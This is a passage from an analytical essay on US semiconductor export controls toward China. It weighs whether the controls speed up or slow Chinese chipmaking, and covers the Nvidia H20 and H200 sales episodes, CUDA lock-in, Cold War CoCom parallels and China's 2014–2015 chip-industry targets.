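ITIF's supporters include corporations, according to a note beside Castro's article. American chip companies lose sales under the controls and would welcome his conclusion. The connection is more direct for Reinsch and colleagues, who thanked two toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, for making their report possible. They claim that the controls are accelerating China's "relative technological gains", but much of their evidence concerns market share and revenue, and some of it comes from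 unnamed companies with the same interest as the funders.

Triolo makes the strong claim most firmly about tools. In American Affairs, he predicts that by 2028 new Chinese factories will probably be able to run with half of their tools made in China, even without government support, which he says was "inconceivable in 2022". He writes in a companion essay, *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, that the controls have "demonstrably accelerated" Chinese alternatives. He is a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, an advisory firm, and many of his industry sources are anonymous, so readers have to take much of his account on trust.

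He is more cautious about AI chips, and thinks China will probably not move away from Nvidia in 2026. He reports that SMIC was getting fewer than ten working Ascend chips from a wafer with room for about sixty. A yield that low fits the weak claim much better than the strong one.

The CSIS localization study makes the weak claim about the present and a hedged version of the strong claim about the future. It accepts that the controls slowed China's deployment of large AI models and have kept it from making chips beyond the 7-nanometre node. It also mentions a 9.8 per cent fall in China's chip output in 2022, but the main controls arrived that October and can't explain most of a full year's decline. In the long run, the study says, the controls "may be achieving a goal" that decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. But it also reports that China had aimed to make 70 per cent of the chips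 it used by 2025 and reached only about 30 per cent, after three years of controls.

Xu's remarks fall between the two claims. He said the industry would not have done what it did without American pressure, which is a broader claim than a gain in market share, but he did not say that Chinese companies now have more or better chips than they could have bought.

### Why a larger share may not be a gain

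One objection is that Chinese chipmakers can gain market share without making enough chips for Chinese companies to train AI models. *The Lithography Loophole*, a June 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes Huawei's production as a fraction of what the American-led industry makes, "starving Chinese AI labs" of the computing power they need to serve users abroad. The toolmakers' gains are open to a similar objection, since a factory that switches to Chinese machines may depend less on foreign suppliers but make fewer good chips.

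Supporters of this view mostly concede the short-term loss but say it is temporary. As Castro puts it, "Delays are not the same as strategic success". Foreign machines give a factory better yields today, but a local toolmaker with a captive customer improves every year, and supporters expect its knowledge to remain after the shortage ends. Triolo expects what toolmakers learn on memory lines to carry over to the harder work of making processors. He also argues that comparing single chips understates Chinese progress, because better memory and faster links between chips can partly make up for weaker individual chips.

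Beijing seems to accept part of this trade-off. Castro points out that Chinese agencies and industry associations have often opposed going back to American suppliers even when Washington eased its rules. But the government also protested in November 2026 when BIS restricted rented computing power, even though the rule pushes more Chinese companies toward Huawei. Beijing apparently wants computing power now as well as a domestic chip industry later.

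The long-run reply also depends on Chinese toolmakers learning to build the most difficult machines. In its paper on the controls' true impact, CSIS accepts that the controls made Chinese companies and officials want domestic tools more, but points out that wanting them is not enough to speed up progress. YMTC's experience shows that captive customers can help Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools, who already had products to sell, but it shows much less about lithography. In the scenario for 2029 and 2030 that Triolo considers most consistent with Huawei's present plans, China still has no EUV machine ready for production, and low yields and high costs continue to limit its output of leading-edge chips.

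## The case that China was committed anyway and the controls hold it back

Chinese officials wanted to replace foreign chipmaking machines before the United States gave them an urgent reason to, so the controls did not start that effort. A government roadmap of September 2015 set targets for domestic tools, including an EUV machine before 2030, and the restriction on ZTE came only in April 2018. Gregory Allen puts this earlier commitment first among the ten findings in his CSIS paper on the true impact of the controls.

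On this view, China's government can pay for factories, engineers and years of losses, but the same spending brings less progress if its companies can't get the best machines or have their chips made at TSMC. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that the controls deny China lithography tools, high-bandwidth memory and design software that Chinese firms can't yet reliably make. It says Chinese AI companies therefore need more chips, more electricity and larger data centres to get the same result.

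Allen worked on AI at the Pentagon before he joined CSIS, and his concern is partly military. In an NPR interview on 2 December 2026, he discussed how advanced American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*, 2026).

### Huawei and SMIC before the cut-off

The best evidence for this position is what Chinese companies were doing just before they lost access. In mid-2019 Huawei launched the first Ascend 910, a 7-nanometre AI chip made by TSMC. Nvidia didn't sell one until the following year. In his December 2025 Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen adds that Huawei had customers waiting, because the Communist Party had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to get rid of foreign technology within three years.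 The United States then cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei couldn't meet the demand, and Nvidia was among the main beneficiaries.

SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped the export in 2019. SMIC still reached 7 nanometres in July 2021 using DUV machines, and Allen told the Senate that it had been stuck there for years. He thinks Chinese chipmakers might now be at or near parity with the world's leaders if they had EUV machines. He also thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been in China without the controls on those chips.

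These are guesses, as Allen's wording shows. An order for one machine falls far short of parity. The Huawei example is harder to dismiss, because the chip existed and its buyers were required to buy Chinese.

Chinese executives have also said that they lack chips more than money. "Money has never been the problem for us," DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024. He said the problem was the bans on advanced chips. An executive at Tencent's cloud business said in May 2025 that computing resources were the most severe problem. Both companies would rather have Nvidia's chips, so these statements are good evidence of a shortage but weaker evidence on whether it helps Chinese chipmakers.

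*Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, makes the fullest case about the chipmakers. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, helped develop the controls in government, so he was partly judging his own work. He said that China's best chipmaking was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by November 2025. At the nodes where China could make chips without severe limits on quantity, it was five generations behind. A factory with only Chinese tools could probably make 90-nanometre chips, which other companies first sold in 2004.

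The earlier and later controls seem to have held SMIC back in different ways. SMIC reached 7 nanometres more than a year before the broad American rules of October 2022, so the most likely reason it got no further is the earlier refusal of EUV. The later rules seem to have limited how much it could make. According to Allen's 2025 CSIS paper, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, SMIC had stockpiled plenty of DUV machines but was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. The lack of inspection tools made it harder to raise yields, and processing fewer wafers gave engineers fewer chances to learn from mistakes. The controls therefore reduced SMIC's practice at making chips, even if they gave Chinese toolmakers more practice by providing captive customers, as supporters of the acceleration case say.

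### Solar panels, electric cars and submarines

Allen points out that China did best in industries with no controls, which suggests that being cut off does not make its industries advance faster. The United States never restricted the machines that make silicon solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the machines. Tesla's factory in Shanghai came to buy more than 95 per cent of its parts locally, according to a Chinese state-run newspaper that Allen quotes. Tesla's suppliers went on to serve its Chinese competitors, and most of its early Chinese employees reportedly left to work for those competitors.

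Foreign toolmakers gave Chinese chip factories some of the same help. Before October 2022, they could legally help the factories plan, install and run advanced production lines. People in the industry told CSIS that this sometimes included contract research on advanced manufacturing processes. Selling to China can therefore build up Chinese competitors too, which tends to be left out of the acceleration case.

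China's success in solar panels and cars shows that it can succeed without controls to spur it on, but this doesn't rule out controls having that effect, and chipmaking tools are much harder to make than either product. Allen accepts this and uses the two industries mainly to warn against judging the controls by anecdote. He thinks a product's complexity predicts Chinese progress better than the controls do.

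He also argues that if the United States let China buy as many American nuclear submarines as it liked, China would take them apart, copy what it could and keep paying for its own shipyards, because it would never trust the sales to last. By the same reasoning, lifting the controls on chipmaking tools wouldn't end China's effort to make its own. FDD makes a similar argument about AI chips, predicting that Chinese firms would use renewed access to stockpile American parts, study them and become self-reliant sooner.

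This is convincing about the government, but the submarine example leaves out the buyers whose behaviour the controls most plausibly changed. The government is the only customer for a Chinese nuclear submarine, whereas companies buy chipmaking tools, and for years they resisted official pressure to buy from Chinese suppliers.

### Whether an old goal means an unchanged effort

The controls may have sped up China's work on chips even though the goal dates from 2015. We can't infer from the goal how hard Chinese officials would have pursued it without the controls, how many private companies would have joined in, or how fast the work would have gone.

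Allen concedes much of this. He says Chinese leaders saw the ZTE case as a turning point, and that the central government afterwards told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry. But he argues that a stronger desire for domestic tools did not necessarily lead to faster progress.

Allen collected figures on the research spending of China's eight largest listed toolmakers. Spending grew very rapidly after 2015, and its growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the controls of October 2022 had set off a boom, one would expect growth to have sped up. Allen thinks the controls of 2018 to 2020 made China more determined but left it with access to American parts and experts. The later controls may have made it more determined still, but by then the toolmakers were already absorbing almost as much investment as they could use, and they also lost much of their foreign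 help.

Allen says the figures fit this reading but don't prove it. Chinese factories were also stockpiling foreign machines, which may have left them with less to spend on domestic ones for a while. Growth rates tend to fall anyway as companies get bigger. The figures also omit the lithography firm SMEE and Huawei's own tool business, which Allen admits could matter a lot. The controls hit Huawei hardest, so its toolmaking is one of the first places to look for a response to them.

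Even on Allen's reading, the early controls may have sped up the toolmakers' progress by frightening Chinese companies without denying them much. The FDD brief doesn't address this possibility. It shows that the controls didn't start the chip drive, then turns to how they obstruct it.

### The claim that the policy has not been properly tried

Many people who hold this position are unhappy with the current controls. In his CSIS paper on DeepSeek, Allen writes that the "worst policy choice" is to regulate aggressively but with large loopholes and weak enforcement, and that this describes much of what the United States has done. Such rules give China both a reason to replace American products and time to prepare.

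Former officials told Allen that the US government knew by December 2022 that Nvidia's A800 and H800 defeated the purpose of the new rules, but did not block them until October 2023. News of the plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked in August 2024, four months before the rule, and Huawei reportedly stockpiled enough of it for at least a year's production. Two little-known Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, bought American tools after promising to make only older kinds of chip. They had too few customers to use all the tools, and by early 2025 much of the equipment had moved to SMIC's most advanced plant, according to Allen's sources.

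McGuire is more concerned with the gap between American rules and those of the Netherlands and Japan. In November 2025 it looked like this:

| What a Chinese buyer might want | From American firms | From Dutch and Japanese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Less advanced tools for an advanced chip factory | Blocked | Largely available |
| Repairs and technical support at such a factory | Blocked | Largely available |
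| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most of them | Available, except parts designed specially for restricted tools |

McGuire described the controls as "working—but not well enough". Engineers from allied countries still worked on site at SMIC and Huawei plants, and he thought China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help.

McGuire would ban sales to anyone in China of all DUV machines and all tools that can handle 300-millimetre wafers, the size every advanced factory uses. A countrywide rule would leave no unlisted company able to buy a machine and pass it on. It would also slow China's production of older chips, which is another of his aims. He would stop foreign engineers from servicing restricted machines in China and cut off Chinese toolmakers' supply of parts from allied countries. He would apply American rules to Dutch and Japanese firms until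 their governments adopted equivalent ones. Because the servicing limits would affect machines China already owns, McGuire expects them to gradually reduce its existing 7-nanometre production, while a ban on new sales would only stop that production from growing.

A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would put much of this into law. U.S. officials would have to seek countrywide tool controls from allies, along with licence requirements for exports to certain Chinese factories and for servicing there. According to a summary from the Senate Democrats, plants belonging to CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC would lose all foreign tools and support. Allies would have 150 days to make progress before the United States acted alone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of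 2026* (2026), but it was still a proposal in late November. David Feith, writing on the website of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, likewise complains that planned controls on tools and their key parts "haven't yet been realized".

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, gave the opposite forecast in October. He expects the MATCH Act to speed up China's development of competing technology, according to a Reuters report cited in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). ASML has a financial stake in the act, which puts up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026).

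The claim that the controls are too loose is hard to test, because its supporters can blame any Chinese advance on a loophole. FDD even treats the black market in chips as proof that the controls work. Smuggling does show that Chinese buyers can't legally get all the chips they want, but every smuggled chip also weakens the controls. A fairer test is to look where the ban was close to complete. China never got an EUV machine, and SMIC stopped at 7 nanometres. Fujian Jinhua, a memory maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2018, nearly went out of business, McGuire says. These cases support his view, although EUV machines are also the hardest to copy, so China might have been without them for a long time whatever the rules were.

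There is also a tension in Allen's complaint about half measures. One of his objections is that they encourage Chinese investment in domestic alternatives, which is a large part of what the acceleration side claims.

### The Cold War precedent

In 1949 the United States and other Western governments, later joined by Japan, began using a body called CoCom to agree on lists of technology to keep from the Soviet bloc. CoCom lasted until 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, compares it with the present controls.

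Some evidence suggests that CoCom worked. Philip Hanson, a leading historian of the subject, concluded that it "probably" delayed Soviet military technology. The official who had run the Pentagon's export controls estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But the Soviet Union also stole and smuggled technology on a huge scale. The Pentagon calculated that these efforts cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s.

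Lind and Mastanduno attribute the Soviet failure mainly to the Soviet economy. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process. At one chemical plant, managers made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times counterclockwise. Chinese companies, by contrast, have shown in batteries, solar power and telecoms that they can take foreign technology and improve on it.

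The comparison with CoCom mostly weakens the case that the controls hold China back, because the Soviet bloc couldn't make good use of much of the technology that got through, whereas China can. The two scholars think such controls work best in the short term, before the target has adapted, and may even speed China up in the long run.

The Soviet example is also a problem for the argument that the controls speed up China's chip industry. The Soviet Union spent four decades under an embargo and never built a chip industry to match the American one, so being cut off is not enough to produce one. Copying didn't help it catch up either, because by the time its engineers had reproduced a Western production line, Western companies had moved on. Chinese firms are also trying to catch up with companies that are still improving, such as ASML and TSMC.

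The precedent is least encouraging for the tougher proposals, which depend on allies. In the early 1980s Washington extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline, and European governments told the companies to honour their contracts. Trade with the Soviet bloc was then at most a tenth of the allies' total, whereas China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan and South Korea. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has already called the act "disproportionate and unacceptable".

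### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that the controls made Chinese companies and officials keener on domestic suppliers, and most of the acceleration side accepts that China has fewer good chips for now. They still disagree, partly over what to measure. McGuire testified that Chinese toolmakers more than doubled their market share after 2020 and that Chinese chipmakers fell further behind the leaders. The controls could therefore look like a failure to someone who cares about market share and a success to someone who cares about parity.

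They also look at different periods. Allen writes in his DeepSeek paper that the controls have given the United States time to be first to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area, and to turn that into a lasting advantage. He doesn't expect a lead of more than a year or two, even with very strict controls. If those years decide the contest, it hardly matters whether China has a complete tool industry in 2040. It matters a great deal to Castro and Triolo, who are thinking about which companies will sell chips and machines for decades. Allen doesn't claim that the delay is permanent. In an interview with NPR (2024), he compared EUV to nuclear weapons, which were extremely hard to build in the 1940s but which North Korea has since made, and said only that China wouldn't get there effortlessly or quickly.

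The deepest disagreement is about what would have happened without the controls. Allen imagines that SMIC would have EUV machines and TSMC would make Huawei's chips, so China would have far better chips but still depend on foreigners for them. Triolo imagines that Chinese factories would have gone on buying American tools while AMEC and Naura waited for a chance to sell theirs. Both could be right about the first few years, but they disagree about whether Chinese companies would then have learned from the foreign machines and replaced them, as they did in solar power, or kept buying them because they were better.

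## Selling China good but not the best chips

Triolo thinks Chinese factories with free access to American tools would have kept buying them. The Trump administration applied similar reasoning to AI chips in December 2025, when it decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. Officials expected that Chinese developers who could buy the chip would keep working with American technology, that Huawei would lose customers, and that China would have less reason to build a complete industry of its own.

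That July, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had told the television channel CNBC that the United States should sell the Chinese enough for their developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a milder case to the Senate on 3 December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that the United States is best off when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. Those two principles roughly describe the H200 policy.

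Huang also thinks restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia would profit from the sales whether or not he is right, but Castro and Triolo describe the same mechanism. If Chinese suppliers grew because their customers lost access to foreign products, restoring that access should reverse some of that growth.

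### Why it is hard to leave CUDA

The argument depends on software as much as on chips. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, and it was built only for them. Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They use a framework such as PyTorch, in which multiplying two large tables of numbers takes one line. To run that line, the framework uses a small program called a kernel, which splits the work among thousands of processing cores and is designed to limit the time they spend waiting for data. Nvidia's engineers have spent many years tuning these kernels. Huawei's platform, CANN, needs its own kernels.

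Moving a simple model from Nvidia to Huawei can therefore be easy, because the researcher's PyTorch code stays the same and only the layer beneath it changes. It gets harder when CANN has no kernel for some operation, or only a slow one. Large developers also write their own kernels to save time and money, which someone who knows the new chip has to rewrite. DeepSeek, for example, wrote parts of the code for its V3 model in instructions specific to Nvidia's chips, partly to cope with the slow links between H800s. Developers then have to test the rewritten code, because different chips can round numbers slightly differently, and a small fault can spoil a training run that takes thousands of chips several weeks.

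The cost of moving to domestic chips keeps Chinese customers with Nvidia only until something forces them to move. Suppose that moving would cost a company $50 million in engineers' time and delays, and that domestic chips would then save it $20 million a year. It would take two and a half years to break even, so it might reasonably stay with Nvidia. If a ban made Nvidia's chips unavailable, the company would have to spend the $50 million anyway. It would then have much less reason to return when the ban ended, since its code would already run on Huawei's chips.

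On this account, selling second-best chips makes sense because CUDA code written for an older Nvidia chip will mostly run on a newer one, and often vice versa. A developer who trains models on H200s still uses Nvidia's software, as do the students and suppliers who learn from that developer. The United States could in principle reserve the best chips for itself and still keep Chinese programmers dependent on Nvidia's software.

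That hold is weaker for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. A finished model uses a fixed set of operations, so a company can adapt it to a new chip once and then run it for months. Researchers who train models keep changing the operations and may need new kernels each time.

The policy is also supposed to deprive Chinese chip designers of revenue they need to pay for their next designs. But they can lose sales to Nvidia only if they have chips left to sell. Triolo reported that SMIC gets fewer than ten working Ascend chips from a wafer. With so few, Huawei can probably sell every one even if Nvidia is also in the market. H200 sales might lower Huawei's prices, but they would mostly add to China's computing power. Huawei would lose much more revenue to them once its foundries could make enough chips to meet demand.

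Another problem is that China's dependence on US chips gives Washington leverage only if Washington might cut off the supply, and a buyer who believes it might has good reason to look for another supplier.

### The H20 in 2025

The administration first tried selling a weaker chip. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,400, against 15,800 for the H100 and H200. Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Lutnick made his remark about addiction while the administration was defending the chip's return.

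Chinese officials discouraged domestic companies from buying the H20. On 31 July the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to late April, before the ban took effect. In the quarter to late October, when Washington was again allowing sales, it sold about $50 million.

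That year the American government banned an Nvidia chip, allowed it again and then asked for a share of the proceeds, while the Chinese government warned companies against buying it. A Chinese company planning a data centre would have had good reason not to become more dependent on Nvidia. Lutnick's talk of getting Chinese companies addicted to American technology can't have helped either, since it gave the Chinese government an obvious reason to intervene.

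Beijing may not have been the only reason for the weak sales. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese firms showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, another chip Nvidia cut down to meet American rules that year, because they hoped Washington would allow more powerful ones. Some companies may have passed over the H20 for the same reason. The H200 was a better test of the policy because it has nearly seven times the H20's computing power and Chinese companies clearly wanted it.

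### The H200 in 2026

Trump announced the H200 decision after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, and BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case in January 2026. The government also wanted a quarter of the chips' value. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips could enter the United States on their way to China and incur a 25 per cent import tariff. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes this route and the anger it caused among people who wanted to deny Chinese labs computing power. The charge could also work against the policy's aim, because if Nvidia passed any of it on to Chinese buyers, Huawei's chips would look cheaper by comparison.

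Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The quantities became public on 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced the release of the licence records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nvidia and its rival AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, by 11 May. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000 and the search company Baidu 43,000. The Pentagon has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military.

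Few of the chips reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Kessler doesn't seem to have been holding up the sales. Three people told The Information that he had pressed his staff to approve them faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

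In July, The Information reported that Beijing was prepared to let some firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, import a limited number of H200s for training. The total might be fewer than 200,000, less than a quarter of what BIS had already approved. Officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border with the mainland, because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Two people gave Reuters that figure, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). One person said several major internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months. Small numbers of chips had also entered through intermediaries.

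Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. When it reported its results on 17 November, it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not say why shipments had stopped or whether the halt would be permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

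The sales figure and the Hong Kong figure are hard to fit together:

$2,400,000,000 ÷ 600,000 = $4,000 per chip

Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion is $4,000 each. Nvidia charges nearly three times that for a workstation card, so the $2.4 billion can't cover the whole stock in Hong Kong. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold, or some belonged to other traders, or the estimate was too high. If Kessler was right in July, almost all of the 600,000 would also have had to arrive in less than four months. If each chip cost $30,000, which is a guess, $2.4 billion would pay for about 80,000, which fits much better with several companies getting 10,000 apiece. The 600,000 figure is rough, but Beijing has refused to approve large imports whether or not it is accurate.

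### Who limited the sales

Beijing limited purchases even when Washington allowed them, and for most of 2026 China's limit was the tighter one. This supports Miller's view that the companies' own wishes would not settle the matter. The officials who defended the H200 policy had treated the number of American chips in China as a US decision.

Under Beijing's reported division between training and inference, China could accept some American chips without becoming very dependent on them. Chinese companies would use H200s for training, where Nvidia's software matters most. Inference, which is easier to move to other chips, would go to domestic chipmakers and bring them customers and revenue. Even a small allocation of H200s is valuable to a single company, since ten thousand is nearly five times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. If Beijing can enforce this division, H200 sales would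 help Chinese AI developers without taking much business from Huawei.

The companies themselves still wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. AsiaOne also reported that the H200 has capabilities Chinese alternatives have yet to match, and that it is particularly useful for training in combination with Nvidia's software. Meanwhile, hundreds of thousands of H200s were apparently stuck across the border.

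ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card, designed for professional workstations, is weaker than the H200, but American rules allow its sale to China. The cards cost about $11,400 each, which made the orders worth over $35 billion. The companies plan to use them mainly for inference, the work Beijing wanted Chinese chips to do.

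These orders are good evidence that Chinese companies prefer Nvidia, but they probably overstate how much. Nvidia told partners to expect only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for, which gave buyers a reason to order more than they needed. Total Chinese orders passed 6 million cards, while Nvidia could make no more than 3 million for the whole world in 2027, one source said. Two of the sources expected Nvidia to use much of its share of TSMC's limited capacity for Rubin, its next platform for large data centres. Even if both governments allow the sales, Nvidia might not supply China with enough chips to keep developers there from turning to Huawei.

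It's also unclear why Beijing refused. China's long-standing goal of self-reliance can't explain it by itself, since officials had tolerated Nvidia's market dominance for years. American cut-offs and reversals had since given them reasons for distrust, and by 2026 Chinese companies also had better domestic substitutes, which made refusal easier. Both changes probably mattered, but it's impossible to tell from the H200 episode how much each contributed.

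If the earlier cut-offs caused the refusal, the United States might have kept China dependent by steadily selling it good chips from the start. That would fit both Huang's argument and the acceleration case. It would not help the administration much, because by December 2025 Chinese officials had already seen years of restrictions and could expect more. A licence that BIS grants case by case, with a tariff attached, is a poor way to persuade them otherwise.

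The policy also did not last long enough to test what happens to developers who can buy freely. Large deliveries seem to have started only after mid-July, and Nvidia had stopped shipping by mid-November. Dependence on software builds up over years as companies hire people, write code and choose designs for their next data centres. The episode is strong evidence that Washington could not make China accept the chips in quantity, but much weaker evidence about whether China would have become dependent if Beijing had let them in.

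### Pressure for tighter rules

An Nvidia spokesperson told the Associated Press on 20 November that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China despite the earlier approvals. The halt came a day after BIS announced its remote-access rule. BIS had not banned the H200, though Technopolis News presented the halt as the closing of a contested loophole. Nvidia may have stopped because Beijing wasn't letting the chips in, because of political pressure in Washington, or because it had better uses for its factory capacity.

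Political pressure was growing. Huang resigned as chief executive that month, and Nvidia reinstated him before the month ended. The board set up a committee on national security and export controls, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The release of the licence records then drew attention to sales the administration itself had approved.

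On 3 December, senators from both parties questioned Huang about the possible diversion of Nvidia's chips to China (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, opened by saying that "our national security was jeopardized". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The senators were angry largely about smuggling, but Warren's complaint about the government could easily extend to the licensed sales.

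Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, goes further and opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in restricting these sales, as Huang does in allowing them.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, said on 20 November that no further limits on older Nvidia chips were necessary: "The proper chip restrictions are in place." BIS defended its H200 licensing by pointing to the January rule, which it said imposed significant security requirements on applicants. The resulting policy was uneven, in that BIS had approved the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent while an overseas data centre would now need a licence before renting Tencent the computing power of about 760 H100s.

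A ban on the H200 would have affected Chinese companies fairly little at that point, because Nvidia had stopped shipping it and Beijing was letting so few in. It would have done more to hinder any later attempt to sell them American chips, because Chinese officials could have pointed to another cut-off.

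## What the Chinese state did before and after the controls

The Chinese government had been funding a domestic chip industry for twelve years when its officials held back imports of the H200 in 2026. The goal of building that industry, the first state fund and the preference for safe suppliers in government purchasing all predate the export controls. Most of the rules that push commercial companies to buy Chinese tools and AI chips came after the controls.

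### The plans of 2014 and 2015

China spent $232.2 billion on imported chips in 2013, more than it spent on imported oil, China Daily (2014) reported. In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *国家集成电路产业发展推进纲要* ("Outline for promoting the national integrated circuit industry"), which still underlies the chip drive. The ministry complained that chipmakers struggled to raise money and were out of touch with their customers, and that heavy imports were bad for information security. It wanted 14-nanometre chips in volume production by 2020 and the main parts of the industry at an advanced international level by 2030. It also called for developing lithography and etching machines, four years before the ZTE case.

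The ministry promised a national investment fund, support for local funds and wider tax breaks. Government buyers in large state-funded IT projects were to choose products based on "secure and reliable" hardware and software, and the ministry encouraged telecoms and internet companies to do the same. But the last item on its list was to open the industry further. Officials wanted foreign chip companies to build factories and research centres in China, and they wanted Chinese toolmakers to sell abroad. The aim in 2014 was closer to matching foreign companies and gaining a larger share of the market than to doing without them.

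The following May, the State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015), a ten-year plan for manufacturing, was blunter about dependence and called on the country to "rely more on Chinese equipment". Premier Li Keqiang repeated the point to foreign chief executives that June, according to The Wire China. In September the State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower, an official body led by a vice premier, issued its *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015), in which Chinese output meets 49 per cent of home demand for chips in 2020 and 75 per cent in 2030. The committee also wanted half of the process tools on 14- to 20-nanometre lines to be Chinese, and it recommended a second and a third phase of the national fund, which was then a year old.

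### What became of the targets

The best-known target is that China would make 70 per cent of its own chips by 2025. CSIS uses it, and so does Li (2026) in *Where has China's push for chip self-reliance taken it?*, who traces it to the five-year plan that ended in 2025. The figure seems to have begun as a target for critical basic components in general, including parts for railways and domestic appliances. USITO's *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan* shows that the 2015 plan set targets of 40 and then 70 per cent for these components. For chips, the roadmap's figures of 49 per cent in 2020 and 75 per cent in 2030 imply about 62 per cent in 2025, assuming a steady rise.

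| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese output as a share of chip demand | 49% in 2020, 75% in 2030 | 14% in 2024 (Goldman Sachs, in Li); about 30% in 2025 (CSIS) |
| Chinese share of chipmaking tools bought in China | 30% in 2025 | 35% in 2025 (CSIS) |
| Process node | 14 nanometres in volume by 2020 | 7 nanometres by 2021, with low yields |

China missed the first target by a wide margin, but probably not by as much as the table suggests. The committee put Chinese chip output at $48.3 billion for 2015. The research firm IC Insights counted $19.3 billion of chips made in China in 2019, according to eeNews Analog's *China will miss 2025 IC self-sufficiency goals*. The two were counting different things, since output didn't fall by more than half in four years. The committee probably added up the revenue of design firms, factories and packaging firms, as Chinese industry statistics usually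 do, and this method can count the same chip three times. Goldman Sachs expects domestic suppliers to meet 37 per cent of demand by value in 2030, about half the share in the roadmap.

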